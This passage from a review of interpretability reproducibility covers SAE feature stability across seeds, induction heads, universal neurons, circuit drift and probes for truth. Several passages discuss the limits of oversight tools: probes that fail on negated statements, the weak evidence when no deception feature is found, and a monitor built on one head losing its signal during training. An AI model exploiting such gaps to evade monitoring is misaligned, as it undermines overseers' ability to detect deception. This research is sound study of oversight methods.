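A feature with a match in 76 of the other SAEs has a *p̂* of 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.04. A feature counted as stable if its *p̂* was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05.

By this standard, 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable and the other 38% were in between. The average *p̂* was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs typically share about three quarters of their features. That is far more than the 42% in Pythia, but the model, the site in the network, the dictionary size and the matching rule all differed. Even within this study, the unstable share differed greatly between settings, at 0.5% in one layer of Gemma-2 2B and 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 features. In GPT-2, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

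Gerasimov and colleagues tested which features matter by removing some and measuring how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team removed four times as many unstable features, which slightly overcompensates for the difference. Removing these barely worsened the reconstruction, while removing the smaller number of stable features worsened it much more. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the team inserted the reduced reconstructions into the model.

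This result also suggests that frequent, strong features are stable because learning them reduces the error a lot, while a rare, weak feature changes the error so little that an alternative would do almost as well. Stable and unstable features also differed in content. Among explanations that scored well, 39% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Typical unstable features responded to words starting with "El" or "Whit", while typical stable ones responded to phrases such as "no longer" or to reflexive pronouns.

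However, the unstable features were not random. Their directions had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable features. A subspace fitted to one SAE's unstable features also described a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own subspace did. This comparison is more informative than the fit alone, because even an arbitrary 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of a random vector's squared length.

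Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features general directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself. Different sets of directions can describe the same plane, as with the rotated pair described earlier. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2.

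Few teams can train 96 SAEs, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from a single training run, using Pythia-70m. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in each of two other runs. With 64 active features per token, six simple statistics distinguished stable from unstable features with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which scored 0.82. How often a feature was active scored only 0.61.

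Features in crowded regions were the stable ones, although the researchers had expected every seed to find the isolated directions instead. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts to which every run devotes many features. The predictor still needs checking on each new model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, but rescaling the statistics for that model raised the score to 0.77.

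The stable share also depended on the number of features active per token. It was 64% with 64 active features and 56% with 128, but only 3% with 256. A description with 256 active features is hardly sparse, because Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions.

### Attempts to raise consistency

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency across seeds and that much of the pessimism about it is unwarranted. They start from a theorem about sparse dictionaries. Suppose each data point combines at most *k* features and no two such combinations give the same result. Then any two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset are identical apart from the order and scale of their features.

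These conditions are demanding. For a dictionary of *d* features, the theorem's dataset contains

*k* × C(*d*, *k*)²

points, where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*. That is 940,800 points for 16 features with three active at a time. Far fewer can be enough in practice. With 50,000 artificial data points of this kind, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for L1 SAEs. But for 16,384 features with 64 active, the formula gives about 10³⁶³ points, and real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly either. The theorem shows that a sparse dictionary can be unique, but it does not guarantee that an SAE trained on a language model will be.

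Dictionary size affected reproducibility even in artificial data. When Song and colleagues gave the SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones, its features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The SAE had room for several acceptable versions of the same feature, and each run learned different ones. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

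On real activations from Pythia-160M, the best TopK configuration reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between runs. The average was 0.96 for the most frequent group of features and 0.51 for the rarest. Similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' explanations 8.3 out of 10 when their cosine was above 0.58, and 1.7 when it was near 0.1.

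The 0.80 is somewhat inflated because Song and colleagues chose the settings of each SAE type to maximise this measure. They also ranked TopK above L1, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Many features in Song and colleagues' L1 SAE were rarely active, which lowered its average, so the training settings may matter as much as the SAE type.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE types on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same dictionary size:

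| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The L1 SAE was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Greater stability did not always mean much worse reconstruction, since JumpReLU explained nearly as much variance as TopK with a third as many unstable features.

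Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for image models, restrict the dictionary more directly by tying each feature to examples from the training data. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they could not get competitive reconstructions. They had more success with pooling, in which they merged the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable features and explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average explanation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse on two other benchmarks. Some features drifted towards less stable directions during the final training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Pooling also requires several SAEs, so the extra computation for checking stability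 becomes part of training.

### Anthropic's features in an open model

In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that SAEs had found interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that amplifying a feature changed the model's output to match. Outsiders cannot rerun this work because the model is not public. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

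The basic results were reproduced. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee. Its activity rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from unrelated to clearly about coffee. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and amplifying the feature changed this to coffee. More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also worked.

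Other features did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead. A feature for Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". Labels were also a poor guide to how features differed. Five features in layer 18 concerned coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten test words to fit each feature's description. By their figures, only two of the five lists activated the intended feature more strongly than the other four features.

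Steering was sensitive to strength. In one example, amplifying a tennis feature by a factor of 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a factor of 2 produced tennis. But the model chose its words partly at random, and Ronge and colleagues show only one continuation for each setting, so a small disturbance unrelated to tennis could have changed the answer from baseball to soccer. Repeating each prompt many times would test this.

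Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, as they acknowledge, so the study shows that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are. The problem may also be the label rather than the feature. Automatic labels describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the text the feature produces. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored features in Google's Gemma 2 models on both properties. Features with a strong effect on the output were much better for steering than features that only matched the input, even when the input-matching features seemed relevant to the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that with a different labelling method, steering with SAE features performed as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights.

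### How much explanation scores depend on the pipeline

SAEs produce far too many features for people to label, so one language model writes the explanations and another scores them. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when irrelevant details of this pipeline change. They examined about 250 features at a time in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, using four kinds of score:

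- **Simulation:** the scoring model predicts from the explanation how active the feature is on each token.
- **Detection:** it picks out the passages that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** it judges whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity:** it labels passages by concept, to test whether high activity is limited to the concept in the explanation.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

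ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means that the scores mostly reflect lasting differences between features. Near 0, they mostly reflect the pipeline. The results for Pythia-160M were as follows:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
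| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Drawing different passages from the same collection was enough to reshuffle the simulation and purity scores completely. Changing the collection is a less clear test, because a feature for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two general collections of text, which such specialisation does not explain well.

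The mean detection score in Pythia varied only from 0.66 to 0.69 across four text collections. But for most types of score, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variance, so a small difference between two papers' scores is weak evidence that one type of SAE is more interpretable.

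Averaging repeated draws can partly solve this. If the errors are independent, averaging ten draws would raise an ICC of 0.18 to about 0.69, by the standard formula for averaged measurements. It would not help the simulation scores, whose ICC was already zero or below. In the seed studies, averages over thousands of features, such as the higher detection scores of stable features, are therefore more trustworthy than the score of any single feature, including the one for Supreme Court citations.

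### A useful decomposition or the model's own units

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Barez and colleagues likewise advise presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. On this view, two dictionaries from different seeds can both be right, and a direction that steers the model remains useful even if no other seed finds it. But a dictionary cannot show that a feature is absent, which is a problem for researchers who have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. If a third of the features appear in only one of nine SAEs, then not finding a deception feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

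Alternatively, the model may have units of its own that current SAEs recover imperfectly. Instability doesn't rule this out. The researchers built the 20 features confined to a plane into the artificial data, and the SAEs still found different directions each time. This view also fits the finding that the features most important for prediction are the most reproducible.

Features can be stable across retraining without being the model's concepts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, normally returns the same directions on every run because its problem has a unique solution, whether or not those directions are the model's concepts. The L1 penalty may similarly make features stable partly by restricting the possible solutions, while making the reconstruction worse.

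Evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units therefore has to come from experiments on the model. Barez and colleagues propose testing whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. Researchers can apply the same tests to a whole subspace, which may be a better target when features are unstable. A claim that a subspace carries spelling information could survive retraining, but a claim about one direction within it probably would not.

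## Attention heads and neurons in models trained from different seeds

Retraining the language model is a harder test than retraining an SAE, because it replaces every head and neuron. Researchers rarely do this with large models, since a second training run costs as much as the first and most developers release only one.

Two families of small models make the test practical. In 2021, researchers at Stanford released five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, comes in sizes up to 12 billion parameters (weights), with 154 checkpoints saved during each training run. The versions with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters each come in nine seeds. Most of the evidence about seeds therefore concerns models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

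### What two networks can have in common

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks what researchers could expect of a retrained copy of a model if heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the original track noun phrases. Researchers can't use the head numbers to predict which heads will do this in the copy, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output. The layer number could matter, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

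Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one network might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- **Functional:** both do the same job.
- **Developmental:** both appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** both sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** both connect to other components in the same way.
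- **Configurational:** both occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

Trott considers only the functional match essential for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other kinds of match strengthen the case, but one can hold without another, so a finding may carry over in some respects but not in others.

### Previous-token heads: the same time, different places

Trott tested the developmental and positional matches on one of the simplest mechanisms in a transformer, the "1-back" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Such heads form the first half of the induction circuit. For a sentence of *n* tokens, Trott scored each head *h* by

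*R*ₕ = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that token *i* gives to its predecessor and the sum runs from the second token to the last. In a three-token sentence, a head that gives 0.9 and then 0.7 of its attention to the previous token scores 0.8.

The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Trott ran them through all nine seeds of the four small Pythia sizes, at 16 checkpoints, and recorded the highest score of any head in each network. In almost every network, strong 1-back attention emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes.

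The timing is less exact than these correlations suggest. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints fall within the first 1,000 steps, when the scores were mostly low, and any two curves that stay flat and then jump will correlate strongly. The checkpoints around the jump are also about a factor of two apart, so the timing matches across networks only to within roughly that factor. Larger models developed 1-back attention somewhat earlier and faster, and reached higher peaks. The higher peaks may be partly due to the number of heads, since the best of 384 heads in the 410M model will tend to score higher than the best of 24 in the 14M model.

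The heads' position was less consistent. In the 14M model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Their placement was far from random, but a claim about "the 1-back head in layer 3" would be false for many of the seeds. Across model sizes, the heads tended only loosely towards the middle layers. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them, so the experiment does not show that they do the same job in every network.

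### Induction heads

The induction head, which completes A B … A with B, is the best candidate for a mechanism that all language models share. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines it by two properties that it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and it raises that token's score in the output (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't be completing a common phrase it has memorised.

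Researchers usually score prefix matching as the average share of attention that a head gives to the correct token during the second pass through a repeated sequence. If the sequence is 50 tokens long and repeated once, a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.014. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B score at least 0.3, and some reach 0.98. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports induction heads in OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters.

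Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. One-layer models never developed them, as the theory predicts, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. They then changed the architecture so that each token's key, the vector that other tokens use to find it, included part of the previous token's key. This change replaces the earlier head's contribution, and with it one-layer models showed the same improvement in using context as deeper ones.

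Few findings in interpretability have recurred so widely, although most of these comparisons involve different models rather than different seeds of one model. One reason is that the definition specifies a test that any head in any layer can pass. Another is that the training data push every model towards the same solution. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7% of 41.7 billion tokens of ordinary training text completed a pair that had already occurred in the same passage. A model that can copy the earlier continuation will predict all of these tokens more easily.

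### What induction heads contribute

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions, but this claim has held up less well. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 while the heads were forming. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced the difference. For large models, the researchers had mainly correlations and described their evidence as preliminary.

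In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

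Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so ablating the best induction heads removed some function-vector heads too. When the top function-vector heads were left intact, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm to few-shot accuracy as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did substantial harm. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models on the older measure, the difference in loss between tokens.

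The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The heads appear in both studies, and they help with the kind of prediction that Olsson and colleagues measured. The mistake was treating one measure of in-context learning as a stand-in for the other. Model size added to the confusion, because both types of head mattered about equally in the smallest of the 12 models.

Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and speculated that models need the simpler induction mechanism to learn the function-vector one. Şahin and colleagues tested a related idea by training a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on tokens that induction could predict. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen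 tokens had almost no effect.

Even so, the model averaged 19.5% on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers removed examples that happened to contain the right answer, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still developed. This kind of learning therefore doesn't require strong induction heads, although the weak ones that remained may have been enough to start it. The main comparison used one seed per model, with two supplementary runs, so the gap between 19.5% and 20.6% could easily be noise.

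### Neurons that recur

Researchers identify induction heads with a test defined in advance. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons that behave similarly across seeds without using a predefined test. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds and computed how strongly each neuron's activity in the first model correlated with that of every neuron in the other four.

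As a baseline for chance matches, the researchers mixed the neurons within each layer at random and searched for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is

*ϱ*ᵢ = average over the other networks of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixtures)

If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and the best mixture has a correlation of 0.2, the excess is 0.6. The baseline tests whether individual neurons match better than arbitrary mixtures of them.

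Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, so GPT-2 small had a larger number of universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, as well as a larger share. The researchers suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but they tested too few sizes to tell.

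Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret and fell into a few families. The most common type responds to one particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, a token's position in the text, grammatical features such as negation, or topics such as places in Canada. A few control the model's confidence. Raising the activity of one such neuron made the next-token probabilities more even but barely changed their order.

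The 1.3% figure depends heavily on the cut-off for calling a neuron universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested several cut-offs on the same five seeds of GPT-2 small in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. Their 5.7% is higher than the original 4.2%, probably in part because they required a match in one other network at a time instead of a high average over all four. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

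Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's output a great deal, while ablating all the others changed it very little. That would mean GPT-2 small could do without about 95% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. They describe the other neurons as a control group, so they may have ablated only a sample of them. The result still suggests that neurons that recur across seeds are unusually important, as the stable SAE features were.

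Patterns among the neurons were far more reproducible than individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that, from about halfway through GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years. In the last layers, neurons that lower such scores become common instead. This arrangement was nearly identical in all five seeds and also appeared in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Matching neurons one by one would have shown almost no similarity between these networks.

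### Circuits through training and across sizes

Individual components can change even within a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used EAP-IG to extract circuits for four tasks, including identifying indirect objects and Greater-Than, from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each of the 154 checkpoints, they kept the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

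In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of "Friday" after "Thursday", also stopped doing this late in training, just as a head six layers later started. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

To test whether the algorithm had changed during training, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training. They then identified the heads of each type again at earlier checkpoints and measured how much of the effect at each step of the algorithm ran through them. The expected types of head accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the algorithm's final step and generally more than 50% at the two earlier steps. None of these scores shifted sharply when individual heads changed roles, and they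 were also high in the larger models.

The Pythia circuits matched GPT-2 small's closely but not completely. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, though the larger models' circuits did. All the Pythia circuits used heads that lower the score of a name already in the prompt. Such heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but they help in Pythia because they mainly lower the score of the wrong name.

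This study did not vary the seed, and all the models came from one family and learned from the same data. Its measure of the algorithm also tests only the explanation the researchers already had in mind, and the dispute over shuffling cards showed that a network can pass such tests while working differently. The swaps still matter in practice, because an engineer who had built a monitor around head 6 in layer 4 would have lost the signal as training continued, even though the model's performance did not drop.

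### Fifty retrainings of the same design

The largest test of seeds so far is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers trained 26 designs of small language model. They trained each two-, four- or eight-layer design 50 times, and each design the size of GPT-2 small five times. They used cosine similarity to compare each head's attention pattern with those of the heads in the same layer of each of the other networks, then averaged the highest score from each network.

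In a typical eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so differences in layer position explain little of the mismatch. In later layers, the heads that matched poorly tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although these correlations were small and noisy.

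Two heads can reach a similarity of 0.70 even if they have little in common beyond attending to the first token. Attention is never negative, and Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often direct most of it to the first token. If two heads each give 0.7 of their attention to the first token and 0.3 to one other token, their cosine similarity is 0.84 even when that other token is different for each head. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, Bali and colleagues did not subtract a chance baseline. They found that heads within the same early or late layer closely resemble one another, so a good match there is easy to find and is weak evidence that a specialised head has recurred.

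Training with AdamW, a variant of the standard Adam method that shrinks the weights in a separate step, also made heads more stable across seeds in the deeper models, with almost no effect on the quality of the models' predictions. Two labs with equally good models could therefore disagree about how reproducible heads are because they trained the models differently.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Part of this difference arises because the measure used for the residual stream ignores rotations of the activations, while the comparison of heads does not. But a finding about what information a layer contains does not depend on which head wrote it, so it is more likely to hold in a model trained from a new seed than a finding about one head.

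A broader description, such as "this model has name movers", does not specify which heads an engineer should watch. Trott argues that whether circuits recur would still matter even if automated tools could soon find them in every new model, because researchers would need a way to describe how models resemble one another. Such tools would also need definitions that work in any network, such as defining an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens.

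## Probes for truth and for the Othello board

Claims about what information a layer contains usually rest on probes. The two most scrutinized claims are that a language model's activations indicate whether a statement is true, and that a network trained only on lists of Othello moves represents the state of the board. In both cases, later teams confirmed that the probes were accurate but disagreed with the original account of what the probes detected.

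### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A linear probe for a yes/no property takes a vector of activations *h* and calculates

*p* = *σ*(*θ* · *h* + *b*)

where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the direction *θ* and the offset *b* until *p* is close to 1 for inputs labelled "yes" and close to 0 for those labelled "no". The standard way of fitting *θ* and *b* is called logistic regression. With the usual penalty on large weights it has a single best solution, so a new seed returns the same probe. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of neurons and can pick up more complicated patterns, but its result can depend on the seed.

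An accurate probe may have computed much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can score well even on networks with random weights.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the probe's own contribution. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these invented labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

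| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but it can learn almost any assignment of labels to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

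*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language because pure memorisation is the best strategy for them, whereas a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe ranked as the least selective on the control task, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would work. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability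 that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

### Looking for truth without labels

A truth probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe rather than what is true, and there are no labels for questions that nobody can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

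CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then looks for a probe *p* that minimises the average of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

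The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25. It is zero with either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so the method separates the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

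Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. That looked like evidence that the method could find correct answers in a model's activations even when its output is wrong.

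But the loss contributed little to this result. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and split the pairs along the direction in which these differences varied most. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy without using consistency.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss using any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains a digit. It assigns *p*(*x*⁺) = 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The loss is zero because the probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be converted into one with the same loss and an arbitrary set of answers. The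 theorems do not establish that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on film reviews using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, CCS identified whether a review was positive, in line with the original result. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt and trained 50 probes that differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The researchers acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether the two labels in the prompt matched.

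In a subtler test with no planted word, the task was to name the topic of a text. The examples in the prompt showed that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the 50 probes gave Alice's answer and the rest gave the right one. A researcher who trained only one probe could have concluded either that the model represents the truth or that it represents Alice's view. Burns and colleagues had trained ten probes and kept the one with the lowest loss, but the theorems give no reason to expect that probe to track the truth.

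### Labelled probes and the word "not"

Labels remove this ambiguity, since a probe for "banana" would fail on labelled data, but a probe can still learn something that merely accompanies truth in the training set. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt on LLaMA 30b the nonlinear truth probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on OPT 6.7b. The finding held, and probes trained on topics such as animals and cities reached 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts that they had not trained on.

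Then they negated the test sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Reversing every answer would have given about 60%, so the probes were not simply guessing. They had probably learned whether the words in a sentence belong together, which correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

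In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between whether a statement is true and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for simple statements that a city is in a country. It was −0.63 for the negated versions, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Since the sign changes, a probe trained on both sets cannot identify true statements by their probability alone.

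This mixed training helped in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, where probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. True and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion model. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on some of the truth datasets, so the larger models represent something beyond plausibility. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traced the failure on negation to the use of a single direction. Its classifier, which uses a two-dimensional subspace, reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

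### Truth and deception probes in 2026

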